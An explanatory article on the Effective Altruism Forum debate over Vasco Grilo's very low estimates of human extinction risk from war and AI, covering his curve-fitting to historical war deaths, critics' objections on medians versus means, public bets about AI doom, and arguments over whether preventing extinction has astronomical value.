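# Criticism of Vasco Grilo's posts on AI risk and cause prioritisation on the Effective Altruism Forum

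## Grilo's estimates of extinction risk and the conclusions he draws from them

Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to use evidence and arithmetic to work out how a given amount of money or work can do the most good. On the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion board, they have long argued about cause prioritisation, which means comparing whole problem areas, such as the risks of advanced AI and the suffering of farmed animals, to decide where to direct money and work. Those who prioritise AI often do so because they think it could kill everyone. Vasco Grilo, a prolific writer on the Forum, thinks human extinction in the next decade is so unlikely, from AI or anything else, that he would rather spend money on helping animals. Since late 2023, other Forum writers have disputed his estimates, his methods and his conclusions.

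Grilo calls himself a "generalist quantitative researcher". *Vasco Grilo*, a short profile on the site of Giving What We Can, which promotes charitable giving, mentions a background in engineering and volunteer work as a charity analyst. His posts from 2022 and 2023 cover the cost-effectiveness of planting trees, bugs in a charity evaluator's models and how to vote on Forum comments. Between 20 June and 23 September 2026 he posted twenty times, mostly links to other people's work.

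Nearly all of this rests on one moral theory, expected total hedonistic utilitarianism. "Hedonistic" means that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences count, so knowledge, freedom or the survival of a species matter only through the experiences they cause. "Total" means adding up the welfare of every being that can feel, whatever its species. "Expected" means multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability before adding. Grilo applies this even to extremely small probabilities, and would value a 10^-100 chance of creating 10^100 years of healthy human life exactly as much as the certainty of creating one such year.

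On this theory, a chicken's pain counts in the same sum as a person's, and human extinction is not bad in itself. Grilo has written that AI outcompeting humans would not necessarily be bad, since humans are unlikely to be the most efficient way of producing welfare in the long run. However, he thinks that keeping near-term extinction risk low is arguably a useful rule of thumb for getting AI to promote welfare. Another Forum user asked whether it would count against the theory if it implied that humans should be destroyed were practical constraints looser than they are. Grilo answered that he would still fully endorse the theory.

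### Priors and tails

Suppose a town has a hundred years of flood records. The river rose by at least 1 metre in ten of those years and by at least 2 metres in one. The town wants to estimate the chance of an 8-metre flood, which nobody has ever seen. The river's past floods are the reference class, the set of events on which the town bases its estimate. The prior is the probability it estimates from those floods alone, before considering this year's snowfall or the state of the dam. The few largest floods are the tail of the record.

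Extending the estimate from 2 metres to 8 requires fitting a curve. One option is a power law, also called a Pareto distribution, under which each doubling in height divides the yearly chance by the same factor. Here the factor is ten, so a 4-metre flood comes once in 1,000 years and an 8-metre flood once in 10,000. Among floods higher than some minimum m, the share higher than x is (m/x)^α, where α, the tail index, sets how fast the tail shrinks. In this example, m is 1 metre and α is about 3.3. Another curve divides the chance by ten for each extra metre. It fits the two recorded points equally well, but puts an 8-metre flood at once in 100 million years. A third might drop to zero at 5 metres, where the river spills over its banks, which would give an 8-metre flood no chance of happening.

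So the records cannot distinguish between rates of once in ten thousand years, once in a hundred million years and zero. Every extinction estimate based on past disasters has the same problem.

### The calculation from war deaths

Grilo's best-known estimate began as a disagreement with Stephen Clare, whose Forum post *How likely is World War III?* put the chance of an extinction-level war this century at about 1 %. Clare used a power law that the political scientist Bear Braumoeller fitted to past wars, under which any war has a 3 in 10,000 chance of causing at least 8 billion deaths. Clare leaned towards the view that war has become less likely since 1945, but still arrived at 0.95 % over 77 years. Grilo converted this to 0.0124 % a year.

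He suspected that the power law exaggerated the probability of the largest death tolls. A power law has no upper limit, but the number of people who can die does, so the true curve must fall faster at some point. In December 2023 he redid the estimate with data from Correlates of War, an academic dataset that records combatant deaths from fighting, disease and starvation between 1816 and 2014. He divided each year's deaths by the world population of that year. Clare and most researchers on war count deaths per war instead, but Grilo objected that a war lasting a century could kill 8 billion people without ending humanity, because births would continue. By his measure, deaths were 0.00319 % of the world's population in the median year and 0.150 % in the worst year.

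These figures exclude civilians. Grilo assumed that combatants make up half of all war deaths, and repeated the calculation with 10% and 90%.

To study the tail, Grilo kept only the deadliest 10 % of years, those in which more than 0.0153 % of humanity died as combatants. That left about twenty data points, twelve of which are the years of the two world wars. He took their logarithms and used a program to fit all 111 types of distribution in a standard statistical library and rank them by how closely they follow the data. From each fitted curve he calculated the chance that deaths reach the whole population, then multiplied it by 10 % because the curves describe only the deadliest tenth of years. Finally, he took the median of the results from the 100 best-fitting curves.

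The result was 6.36 × 10^-14 a year, or roughly one chance in 16 trillion. Clare's figure is about two billion times as large. Changing the share of combatants moved the median to as low as 2.22 × 10^-15 and as high as 9.02 × 10^-10, a smaller spread than the gap between the result and Clare's figure.

Changing the curve had a much larger effect. When Grilo fitted a power law to his own data, he got 0.0122 % a year, almost exactly Clare's estimate. When he fitted a generalised Pareto distribution, which includes the power law as a special case but can also bend downwards and stop, he got exactly zero. The two curves fitted the recorded years about equally well. Across all 111 types of curve, assuming combatants made up half of deaths, the estimates ranged from zero to 2.95 % a year. His disagreement with Clare therefore has very little to do with the new dataset or counting by year. It comes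 from not singling out the power law, and from using the median to summarise the conflicting estimates, a choice his critics soon attacked.

Grilo acknowledged that his estimates "can all easily be wrong by many" orders of magnitude, and that new weapons, or a war that led to the collapse of civilisation, might justify a much higher figure. He also told Clare that 6.36 × 10^-14 was a prior and not his best guess. Yet he concluded that it would take extraordinary evidence to justify believing that an AI, biological or nuclear war had a decent chance of killing everyone. These positions are in tension, because a number that may be off by many orders of magnitude is a weak basis for demanding extraordinary evidence from people who reject it.

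Grilo (2024) returned to the question in *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* with a longer record, a catalogue of conflicts from 1400 to 2000 that includes civilian deaths. The median annual extinction risk over all the distributions was again zero, but the 95th percentile was 5.02 %. He rejected the higher figure because, at that rate, humanity would have had almost no chance of surviving the 601 years on record. Because of this spread, he put more weight on another method, fitting power laws to smaller and smaller portions of the tail. With a little under half of the years included, the annual risk is close to Clare's. When the fit starts at years in which 0.1 % of humanity died, the risk is roughly 0.001 %. With only the 32 deadliest years, it falls to 8.98 × 10^-12, because the recorded tail drops steeply beyond 0.1 %.

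This is better evidence than the median of a hundred curves, since it shows where in the data the low number comes from and how few events it depends on. The catalogue misses most early deaths, so Grilo scaled them up using guesses from its compiler, Peter Brecke, who described them as little better than wild. The correction multiplies deaths in the Thirty Years' War (1618 to 1648) by about twelve and makes the early seventeenth century the deadliest period on record, ahead of both world wars. The thirty or so worst years in the corrected series all lie within a factor of two of one another. One long war with similar losses each year would produce such a steep drop, whatever the true odds of a far larger war.

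Grilo also estimated the annual risk of human extinction from nuclear war by considering the steps through which it might kill everyone. His estimate was 5.53 × 10^-10, about 9,000 times his prior based on past wars but only about 0.01% of the 5 × 10^-6 that he attributes to the philosopher Toby Ord.

*In favour of exploring nagging doubts about x-risk*, a Forum post from June 2024, cited Grilo's work on conflict as one way to arrive at a low estimate of the odds of human extinction this century. Its author still regarded AI as the most serious source of existential risk (the risk of losing humanity's long-term future). Grilo's figures for war are not enough to settle whether that is correct.

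### The guess about AI

Grilo agrees that they do not. He told Clare that a probability as small as 6.36 × 10^-14 a year would make no sense for AI. He does think past wars give strong grounds for doubting that a war fought with AI would kill everyone, but the danger he takes most seriously is natural selection favouring AIs over humans. He prefers the extinction of species as the reference class for that danger.

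A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which suggests a chance of extinction of about 10^-6 a year. Grilo started from that number in 2024 while discussing a bet with Greg Colbourn, a Forum member who expects AI to kill everyone soon. He divided it by 10 because he thought humans had tight control over AI development at the time, and added that he had not engaged much with AI risk. He then broke the result down into a 0.1 % chance that the world economy would grow by at least 30 % in a single year before 2027 and a 0.01 % chance of extinction if it did. These multiply to 10^-7, but Grilo said he had chosen them to be consistent with that total, so they are not independent evidence for it.

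His figures have since shifted, and they are easy to confuse because some are per year and others per decade. In June 2024, in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Grilo (2024) put the risk at 10^-7 a year for the next ten years, or about 10^-6 in total. In another comment he also gave 10^-6 over ten years, comparing it to his own chance of being killed by lightning. By 2025 his ten-year figure was 10^-7. The mammal record suggests 10^-5 for that period, but he now discounted it a hundredfold, arguing that humans live all over the globe and are much less threatened by competitors and climate change, the usual killers of mammals. In a separate comment he gave 10^-8 for the coming year, which is consistent with this later figure.

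The discount, whether tenfold or a hundredfold, is Grilo's judgement of how much safer humans are than other mammals, and isn't derived from a dataset. AI might itself make humans less safe. He has said he would revise his view if an AI catastrophe killed a million people within a year, or if a quantitative model with empirical inputs gave a high risk.

Grilo's most recent estimates are also low. He reposted on the Forum *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay in which Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that the case for AI catastrophe lacks empirical support. In the comments, in the first half of 2026, he put the chance that a single being comes to dominate all others within ten years at less than 0.001 %. He called this upper bound "just a guess", but one he endorses. He also thought the chance of human extinction this century was "much lower than 1 %".

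Some people who build AI systems see the risk very differently. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported in September that Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at the AI company Anthropic that works on keeping AI systems aligned with human intentions, puts the probability of extinction within the next decade at over 10%. The main figures, converted to annual rates, compare as follows.

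| Estimate | Chance of human extinction per year |
|---|---|
| Hubinger, September 2026 | more than 1 in 100 |
| Clare, war only | 1.24 × 10^-4 |
| Typical mammal species | 10^-6 |
| Grilo, all causes, June 2024 | 10^-7 |
| Grilo, all causes, 2025 | 10^-8 |
| Grilo, nuclear war, from the inside | 5.53 × 10^-10 |
| Grilo, war prior from deaths since 1816 | 6.36 × 10^-14 |

Grilo's estimates for war and nuclear weapons account for only a few per cent of his total, so AI appears to supply most of the rest. Rejecting the whole war calculation would therefore leave his view of AI almost unchanged, and trusting that calculation is no reason to accept the figure of 10^-7 for AI.

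### From the estimates to the donations

If extinction within ten years has a probability of 10^-7, the expected number of deaths among the 8 billion people now alive is about 800. At Hubinger's 10 % it is 800 million. At the lower probability, preventing extinction has no special advantage over ordinary charity unless the lives of future generations give it one. Grilo (2024), in *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, says he once believed that those lives made reducing the risk astronomically valuable, but he now rejects that inference even for much higher levels of risk.

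Grilo's giving changed in line with his estimates of extinction risk. By June 2024, 78 % of his donations had gone to the Long-Term Future Fund, which mainly supports work on AI safety, but he wrote then that he had grown increasingly sceptical of such work and thought the best opportunities were in animal welfare. He estimated that campaigns pressing companies to improve the lives of chickens produce a benefit equivalent to 15 years of healthy human life per dollar. This is about 1,440 times his figure for the top charities of GiveWell, which evaluates global health programmes. The ratio depends on how much a chicken can suffer compared with a human, which is a separate question from extinction risk and at least as uncertain.

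Grilo is now less confident in the chicken campaigns. In autumn 2026 he wrote that he had little idea whether they raise or lower total welfare once he counts their effects on tiny animals in soil, and that he would rather fund research to reduce the uncertainty.

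## Since late 2023: whether past deaths can bound the risk from war and AI

Most objections to Grilo's war estimate appeared in the comments beneath it. Several were about whether past wars are any guide to future ones.

### Cars, asteroids and new kinds of war

One commenter said Grilo's method could also be used to argue that AI is extremely unlikely to kill everyone, since AI is a machine, and machines such as cars and factory equipment kill only a tiny fraction of the world population each year. The commenter thought this was a bad argument because it lumps advanced AI together with cars, and suspected that people who fear an extinction-level war also have in mind something unlike any past war.

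Grilo agreed that car deaths are the wrong evidence about AI. He defended using species extinctions instead by citing an analysis by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt. Species usually die out because of a natural catastrophe, habitat loss, or the arrival of a species that they have had no chance to adapt to and that does not need them. Advanced AI is much more like such a species than a car is. The choice of evidence greatly affects the estimate, since the mammal extinction rate of 10^-6 a year is about 16 million times Grilo's prior for war.

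Grilo still relied on the historical record for war itself, and Clare objected to this. Clare did not think the Second World War was just an unlucky draw from the same distribution as earlier wars. Globalisation, machine guns and bombs had made larger wars possible, he argued, but about a third of Grilo's dataset predates 1900. Clare thought the distribution had shifted again since 1945. In an earlier post, *How bad could a war get?*, Clare and Rani Martin saw no strong reason to assume an upper limit on deaths in a war fought with AI commanders or autonomous weapons.

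Grilo replied that weapons have improved enormously since 1400, but the share of humanity dying in conflicts has shown no clear trend. Defences improve along with weapons, and larger wars may also be rarer. He added that the capacity for destruction has recently fallen by some measures. The area that a nuclear first strike could destroy has fallen 89.2% from its 1962 peak, and military spending is a smaller share of the world economy than in 1960.

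The flat trend is weak evidence against Clare, because a record of deaths doesn't capture the danger from unused weapons, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The trend also depends on the scaled-up guesses for early conflicts. A straight line through the corrected series slopes slightly downwards, but Grilo has said he does not know whether it would still do so under a different correction.

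Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, asked what the method would give for asteroids. Asteroids have killed so few people in the past 200 years that extrapolating from those deaths would make an impact that kills a billion people seem almost impossible. He argued that either the method gives a very bad prior for asteroids, or it is normal for other evidence, such as data on past collisions, to shift such a prior by many orders of magnitude.

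Grilo answered that extrapolation becomes less reliable the further it goes beyond the data. By his estimate, the worst year of war since 1816 killed 0.3 % of humanity, so extinction would be a little over 300 times as bad. He guessed that the worst year for asteroids killed fewer than 800 people, so extinction would be at least ten million times as bad. He also cited a 2022 model by Salotti that implies an extinction risk from asteroids and comets of 2.2 × 10^-14 a year, so a tiny estimate would have been about right. But Greenblatt had asked about a billion deaths, not extinction. Grilo also used a model of impacts to check the result, and nobody has comparable outside evidence for a future war.

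### Mean or median

Grilo's use of the median to combine his conflicting curves drew the most technical objections. Greenblatt thought Grilo should use something close to the arithmetic mean. For the 100 best-fitting curves, the median is 6.36 × 10^-14 a year and the mean is 0.132% a year. The mean is about 20 billion times the median and ten times Clare's original estimate.

A few high curves produce nearly all of that difference. For example, if 99 curves give zero and one gives 1 %, the mean is 0.01 %, close to Clare's figure, while the median is zero. Raising the 99 curves to 10^-9 would barely change the mean, and raising the high curve to 50 % would not change the median.

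Greenblatt's case for the mean starts from the fact that only one curve can be the true one. If w_i is the probability that curve i is right, and p_i is the extinction risk according to that curve, the overall risk is

w_1 p_1 + w_2 p_2 + … + w_n p_n.

With equal weights, this is the arithmetic mean. Greenblatt imagined ten models of the tail that seem equally likely beforehand, with too few extreme events to tell them apart afterwards. The town with the flood records is in this position. Its three curves put an 8-metre flood at once in 10,000 years, once in 100 million years and never. If they are equally credible, the yearly chance is about 1 in 30,000. A town that planned for the median, 1 in 100 million, would be ignoring a one-in-three chance that the danger is 10,000 times greater. Another commenter concluded that the possibility of a fat tail dominates the uncertainty, so the priority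 is to rule it out.

Grilo accepted that this was in a sense right in theory, since the curves are mutually incompatible, but he thought that in practice taking the mean discards information from low predictions. As an example, he gave seven forecasts from 10 % down to 10^-7, each a tenth of the one before. Their median is 0.01 % and their mean is 1.59 %, which is about what one would get by treating the lowest four or five as zero. He also quoted an example in which an outsider says 10 % and an insider with private information says either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. The mean is about 5 % in both cases, so the insider's information barely affects it. The geometric mean of the odds gives 1.04 % in the first case and 0.33 % in the second.

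He also had some evidence from forecasting. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median of users' predictions has performed better than the mean. Samotsvety, a group of successful forecasters, dropped the highest and lowest of seven predictions about a nuclear strike on London and took the geometric mean of the rest. The predictions differed by a factor of a million, and Greenblatt said both the spread and the method scared him.

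These examples are about people, and a forecaster who gives a very low number may know something that the others don't. A curve from a statistical library gives a low number only because of its shape, and curves that give high numbers fit the data about equally well. A track record on Metaculus also couldn't show which method works for probabilities near 10^-14.

Grilo found, though, that the simple mean stays astronomically low until one includes at least 34 curves, and that the 34th alone raises it to 6.45 × 10^-6. He thought a single outlier should not have so much influence. The result also depends on which curves the programmers happened to include in the library, and nobody in the thread had a good argument for weighting them equally. Clare also suggested the geometric mean, but it is zero whenever any curve gives zero, as the best-fitting one does.

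Grilo's best argument was that the high curves imply far too high a chance of a large war killing everyone. A curve that gives an annual risk of at least 0.0122 %, roughly Clare's figure, must also give at least a 14.8 % chance that a war kills everyone if it kills a tenth of humanity in a year. Metaculus users put the chance that a catastrophe kills 95 % of people, once it has killed 10 %, at 5 % for a nuclear catastrophe and 10 % for a biological one, and even a catastrophe that deadly would leave 400 million survivors.

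Unlike the median, this is a reason to doubt the high curves themselves, but it does not bring the risk down to Grilo's number. The best-fitting curve with a conditional chance of 1.44 %, about a tenth as high, gives an annual risk of 3.41 × 10^-7, which is some 360 times lower than Clare's figure but still five million times higher than Grilo's 6.36 × 10^-14.

Grilo also sharpened his point that a power law ignores the size of the population. Under a power law, a war with 800 million deaths is as likely to reach 8 billion as a war with 8 billion is to reach 80 billion, but 80 billion deaths are impossible. Clare replied that the power law at least has some theoretical support, and he had seen none for the alternatives. Grilo answered that extreme value theory, the mathematics of rare large events, favours the generalised Pareto curve, which had given him an estimate of zero. The limit on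 population shows that the power law fails somewhere, but not that it fails well before everyone is dead.

### Can anyone be that confident?

Clare's simplest objection was that Grilo's number was too low. An annual chance of 6.36 × 10^-14 means one extinction-level war in more than 15 trillion years, over a thousand times the age of the universe. Clare did not think the world was that safe, given the war in Ukraine, the conflict in the Middle East, the tension over Taiwan, the 12,000 nuclear warheads and the military interest in AI. He knew that Grilo was only proposing a prior, but thought that starting so low would make it unreasonably hard to change one's mind. Raising the probability to 1 in 10,000 would require evidence about 1.6 billion times as likely to appear before an extinction-level war as otherwise.

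Grilo said that he did not intend the prior as a formal starting point for updating, though he saw some merit in using it that way. He also distrusted the intuition behind the objection. He argued that people did not evolve to distinguish 10^-14 from 0.01 %, since both are negligible next to an ordinary person's yearly risk of dying, and that they tend to assign probabilities between 1 % and 99 % to anything they don't understand. He added that if his method had a fundamental flaw, Clare's very similar method probably had it too, so the right response would be to look for a better method rather than divide Clare's figure by ten.

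This last point is fair to Clare's estimate, but it weakens both estimates. If neither can be trusted, past war deaths do not place a useful upper limit on the risk.

Another commenter compared a probability of about 10^-14 to tossing a fair coin 46 or 47 times and getting only heads. The commenter argued that the coin's probability is stable because we know how coins work, while many things could change Grilo's estimate. The financial crisis of 2008 had made the commenter wary of models with astronomically small odds. The commenter also thought that Grilo was measuring the wrong thing, since a war might kill most people and leave the rest so vulnerable that something else kills them: "The last human will possibly die of something quite ordinary." Grilo agreed that one catastrophe makes the next more likely, but guessed that the risk of the first is often a good proxy for the overall risk.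 His curves can't be used to test that guess because they cover only deaths in war.

Aaron Clauset, who has studied the statistics of events like these for two decades, gave the harshest verdict in his comments on Grilo's draft. He called the calculations fun, "but they are not science". He thought they could serve as elaborate thought experiments, but that nobody should believe they are accurate in the long run. He also said that the largest wars are so few that chance alone will often make the tail of the data drop steeply, even when the true distribution is a power law, and that Grilo's measure of fit, R^2, is a poor test for this kind of data. He recommended first working out which curves are statistically plausible and then treating those as an ensemble.

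Grilo kept the steep drop as evidence, though he agreed that the noise should reduce its weight. He published Clauset's verdict in the post and replied that Clauset's 2018 paper had appeared in a scientific journal. That paper estimated a 50% chance of a war with a billion battle deaths within 1,339 years. This reply does not answer the technical criticism, and the estimate concerns a war that would leave most of humanity alive.

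The argument resumed in 2024 under *The Precipice Revisited*, a Forum post by Toby Ord. Grilo had calculated an annual extinction risk from nuclear war of 5.93 × 10^-12, and asked Ord about his estimate of 5 × 10^-6, which is about 843,000 times higher. (Elsewhere, including later in the same thread, Grilo gives 5.53 × 10^-10, about 90 times his other figure.) One commenter asked how he could think extinction possible and still put the odds against it at more than 100 billion to one. Giving almost any weight to a more pessimistic model would make the estimate far higher. A 1% credence in Ord's figure would alone contribute 5 × 10^-8, over 8,000 times Grilo's total.

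Grilo said he had allowed for model uncertainty by assuming a one-in-a-million chance of extinction if the world could not produce enough food. He added that a model deserves less weight when its predictions are implausible, and that a high extinction risk is implausible given past conflicts. But his low prior from past conflicts comes from discounting the models that predict a high risk, so it can't justify discounting them again.

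Linch, another Forum member, could see how history might support a prior of 10^-6 or even 10^-9, but nothing much lower. Linch reasoned that there have been perhaps 4 billion species, so even if none had died out through conflict, that record would only support a prior of about 1 in 4 billion. Grilo called this too agnostic. He said the same reasoning would imply that the chance of someone born in 2024 growing tall enough to reach the Sun could not be much below one in a million, because humans have existed for only about a million years.

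Linch replied that people rule out such a person on physical grounds, not by fitting a curve to human heights. Muscles could not support the body, there would not be enough food or air, and someone who grew 2 feet a year for 120 years would reach only 240 feet. Linch argued that there are no comparable physical arguments against extinction by war. A normal curve fitted to men's heights also makes a height of 242 cm seem vanishingly unlikely, but Linch offered to bet on it at a million to one. Another commenter pointed out that several people born since 1980 have grown taller than that. Grilo declined the bet. He said his method would not have made this mistake, because he fits the extremes of the record, not the middle, and the 33rd tallest person on record was 242 cm.

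That defends his choice of data, but not his confidence in the curve. Linch doubted that even strong theoretical reasons could justify odds of more than about 100 to 1 in favour of a particular shape. If there is a 1% chance that the curve is wrong, and the annual risk is 1 in 10,000 in that case, the total annual risk is at least 1 in a million, however low the estimate from the curve is.

### Bets about AI

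Grilo does not apply the war prior to AI, so none of this directly tests his view of AI. He has offered to back that view with money.

Grilo announced his best-known bet on 4 June 2024, in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*. Colbourn thought that artificial general intelligence was at most five years away and would bring a 90 % chance of doom. Because Colbourn could not collect any winnings if AI killed everyone, Grilo paid in advance, giving €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they owe Grilo, or an organisation he chooses, €20,000 plus inflation.

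Zach Stein-Perlman objected that Colbourn could have done better by borrowing the money and repaying perhaps 15,000. Colbourn answered that banks would not lend to him without a stable income, and that he mainly wanted to show how serious he was. Another commenter saw that motive as a problem, because bets reveal less about what people believe if they accept poor odds for publicity. Colbourn denied that the odds were poor. He put the chance that doom would cancel the debt at 50%, which makes receiving 10,000 now and owing 20,000 later a roughly even bet. Others worried that he might not pay, since someone who expects the world to end has little reason to set money aside. He said that a contract secured on his house might not be enforceable.

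The terms of the bet also reveal very little about Grilo's own estimate. He calculated that the bet was worthwhile for him if he could expect to receive at least 60 % of the transfer. Setting aside the risk that Colbourn fails to pay, anyone who puts the chance of doom by 2028 below 40 % should be willing to take Grilo's side, and at least one commenter who described himself as concerned about AI offered to do so. If the annual risk were 1 %, humanity would still have about a 96 % chance of reaching the end of 2027, so survival could count against Colbourn's view but would not show whether the annual risk is 1 % or one in ten million.

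*I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$ that the unemployment rate* (Grilo, 2025) describes another bet, which Grilo made in May 2025 with Manheim, who has an exceptional forecasting record. If US unemployment averages more than 8 % in 2027, Grilo donates $2,000 to an organisation or fund of Manheim's choice. Otherwise, Manheim donates $1,000 to one of Grilo's choice. The bet favours Grilo if he has more than a two-in-three chance of winning.

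Manheim explained that he was partly betting on a recession and on bad economic policy, so a win for him would not show that AI had replaced workers. Thomas Kwa thought 2027 was too early for AI to have replaced workers and would have taken Grilo's side. Dan Keys wanted people to bet only when they expect a clear profit, because a bet that both sides consider roughly fair tells onlookers less. Manheim had called this one close to fair. When a reader asked what would happen if the official data became unreliable, Grilo said the bet would use whatever figures were in the Federal Reserve's database. Manheim later suggested appointing an arbiter or calling off the bet if the government stopped publishing the figures for political reasons.

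Kwa also proposed a bet on nuclear extinction that would test Grilo for overconfidence and that he could lose without anyone dying. Kwa would stake $2 against Grilo's $98 that Grilo would one day raise his probability of nuclear extinction at least fiftyfold. A consistent forecaster cannot expect their probability to move in a particular direction, so the chance of ever raising it fiftyfold should be at most 1 in 50, the break-even chance at these odds. Grilo responded with a different bet, on whether world energy use would grow by more than 25% in a single year before 2035, and Kwa declined it.

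Bets on superintelligence have been harder to arrange. In *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?*, Grilo (2025) offered to bet $10,000 at even odds that a Metaculus question on superintelligent AI would not resolve by the end of 2028. The commenter Pivocajs, who expects superintelligence to go badly, described the possible outcomes as being dead with $10,000 or alive and owing it. Grilo suggested a later date to compensate. If the other side then had a 60 % chance of winning, and an 80 % chance of being paid after a win, they would still expect a profit of 8 % of the stake. He admitted that no date would satisfy someone pessimistic enough. A few days earlier, he had attributed the lack of takers to people not really believing in short timelines. Pivocajs's objection is another possible reason, and the commenter yanni kyriacos had already raised a third, that people worried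 about AI can simply donate the money to make AI safer.

In January 2026 another commenter, fergusq, noticed that the Metaculus question is about how long superintelligence takes to follow a "weak" general AI. If the weaker milestone is ambiguous, the question might never resolve cleanly, even after superintelligence arrives. Grilo replied that neither side would pay in that case, and kept defending the offer.

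Greenblatt countered with a different kind of offer, in which Grilo would pay him $50,000 at once and get $75,000 back if AI could not do a typical senior software engineer's job by 2031. Grilo said that this was too much of his savings, and that he also expected AI to automate most software engineering by then. He doubted that this would lead to explosive economic growth. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the length of tasks, largely in software, that AI can complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every 3.6 months. Such progress is evidence about how soon AI will automate engineering, on which Grilo and Greenblatt partly agree, but much weaker evidence about whether AI will then kill everyone.

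### Where the exchanges stopped

The two sides disagreed least about war. Clare conceded at the start that his estimate was very likely too high, and that he should have put more weight on models with much lower estimates. After seeing the 14.8 % figure, he suggested he might have been about ten times too high. He still thought a war killing at least a tenth of humanity might have an annual chance of 1 % or more. At that rate, such a war would be more likely than not within 77 years, which is hard to reconcile with the roughly 10 % chance he had given to a war as bad as the Second World War this century. Grilo replied that 14.8 % was probably too high by many orders of magnitude, and kept his prior.

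Grilo also kept the median, though he allowed that some weighted mean could be reasonable. Greenblatt granted that his asteroid comparison might apply better to Grilo's earlier post on terrorism. Grilo admitted to Linch that it is unclear from the record of conflicts whether the annual risk is above or below 10^-9. Linch admitted that he had no satisfactory model of nuclear extinction to replace Grilo's. The bets with Colbourn and Manheim run to the end of 2027.

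## Since June 2024: whether preventing extinction has astronomical value

Grilo puts the risk of extinction over ten years at 10^-7. If survival leads to 10^52 further lives on average, removing even that risk is worth 10^45 lives, and he agrees that his low estimate does not avoid this conclusion. On 9 June 2024 he posted an argument about the other factor in the calculation, the value of survival.

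Grilo put the expected value of the future at 1.40 × 10^52 human lives, assuming it could hold anywhere from 10^23 to 10^54 lives, with every tenfold step equally likely. At the upper end, digital people use all the resources that humanity could ever reach. He multiplied the expected value by 2.17 × 10^-13, a typical threshold for how much a dollar must reduce existential risk to be well spent, and got 3.04 × 10^39 lives per dollar. He still thinks the expected value of the future is about 10^52 lives, but denies that preventing extinction in the next few decades would secure much of that value.

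### Where the probability goes

If humanity becomes less likely to die out by 2050, other futures must become more likely. Grilo thinks the probability mostly moves to futures only slightly better than extinction by 2050, such as one in which the last human dies a little later. He compared this to a pen that disappears from his desk while he is away for ten minutes. Light can travel 180 million km in that time, so the pen could in theory be that far away, but it is probably still in his home.

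He gave a numerical version in September 2024, in reply to the commenter Toby Crisford (not Toby Ord). It has 101 possible futures, numbered 0 to 100, where future i is worth 10^i − 1. Future 0 is extinction in 2025 and is worth nothing, future 1 is worth 9, and future 100 is worth about 10^100. In the example, humanity has a 99% chance of future 100 and a 1% chance of future 0, and somebody removes the 1% chance of extinction.

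If all of the moved probability goes to future 1, the gain is 0.01 × 9 = 0.09. If it goes to the surviving futures in their existing proportions, all of it goes to future 100, and the gain is about 10^98. Grilo expects a result very close to the first. But the gain from future 100 stays below 1 only if less than one part in 10^98 of the moved probability goes there, which is a far more extreme claim than any of his estimates for war.

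In the original post, Grilo used a smooth curve on which the extra probability going to a future worth v lives shrinks in proportion to e^-v, or by a factor of about 2.7 for every additional life. For a future worth 1.40 × 10^52 lives, the extra probability is practically zero. But on the same curve, preventing extinction with certainty would gain only a life or two, even though 8 billion people are already alive. Grilo offered the curve only as an illustration and said he had no strong view on its exact shape, but whether preventing extinction has astronomical value depends on that shape. The table shows the results for futures ranging from 1 to 10^54 lives when the probability taken from extinction falls off at different speeds.

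| Probability moved to a future worth v lives is proportional to | Average value of the futures that replace extinction |
|---|---|
| e^-v | 2 lives |
| 1/v^2 | 124 lives |
| 1/v^1.5 | 10^27 lives |
| 1/v | 8 × 10^51 lives |

Grilo's war estimates also depended on how fast a tail shrinks, but he could at least fit that tail to recorded wars, whereas there is no record of civilisations that narrowly escaped extinction.

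### What would have to cancel

Crisford thought the gain could be worked out without guessing at a curve. Let p be the chance of extinction in the next year, and U the expected value of everything after that year if humanity survives it. The expected value of the future beyond next year is then

p × 0 + (1 − p) × U.

Reducing p by a small amount dp adds U × dp. If U is astronomical and dp is not astronomically small, the gain is astronomical.

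This assumes that U stays the same, but in Grilo's example it changes. Without intervention, a humanity that survives 2025 is certain to reach future 100, but with intervention it has a 1% chance of ending up in future 1 instead. Crisford asked whether Grilo really meant that preventing extinction in 2025 would make extinction more likely in later years, given that humanity reached them. Grilo said yes, because he thought it was much easier to turn a world that ends in 2025 into one that ends in 2026 than into an astronomically valuable one. He did not expect people to get worse at preventing extinction.

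Crisford found this very unlikely, since people who learn to reduce the danger in 2025 should, if anything, be better at it in 2026. The chance of reaching the far future is the chance of surviving this year, times the chance of surviving next year if we survive this one, and so on. Raising the first factor raises the product unless the later factors fall by just enough to offset it, which he called a "weird conspiracy". The offset also has to be almost perfect. If U is 10^52 lives, and somebody removes a 1% risk, later dangers could undo 99.9% of the benefit and still leave a gain of 10^47 lives.

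There is some truth in Grilo's picture. Owen Cotton-Barratt, another commenter, noted that nearly dying is evidence of being in a dangerous situation. A world that has just stopped one engineered pandemic may well face another, so its prospects are probably worse than those of a world that was never in danger. That could halve the gain or cut it a hundredfold, but it is hard to see how it could cut it by a factor of 10^40.

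The commenter finm suggested more specifically that the gain could disappear because the measures that prevent extinction might also rule out the best futures. Their net effect could then be small or even negative. In finm's analogy, someone stranded on an island can risk a week on a raft or wait two months for a ship, which is safer but leaves them in poor health for life. finm's objection to Crisford's formula is better than Grilo's own, because it gives a reason for U to fall. But it would have to be argued for each measure separately, whereas Grilo meant his claim to apply to all of them.

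### Births, bullets and near misses

Grilo also drew an analogy with his own life expectancy. One year of human life on Earth is such a small part of 1.40 × 10^52 lives that protecting humanity for a year is like protecting him for 1.80 × 10^-35 seconds, and removing his risk of death for that long would barely lengthen his life.

Crisford agreed, but thought this was because almost no risk falls in such a short time. Someone who plays Russian roulette takes an instantaneous risk and loses a corresponding share of their life expectancy. Cotton-Barratt made the same point about birth. It takes up about 0.0001% of a person's life, yet medical care during birth can add far more than that to life expectancy. He asked what makes this possible and why it would not apply to extinction.

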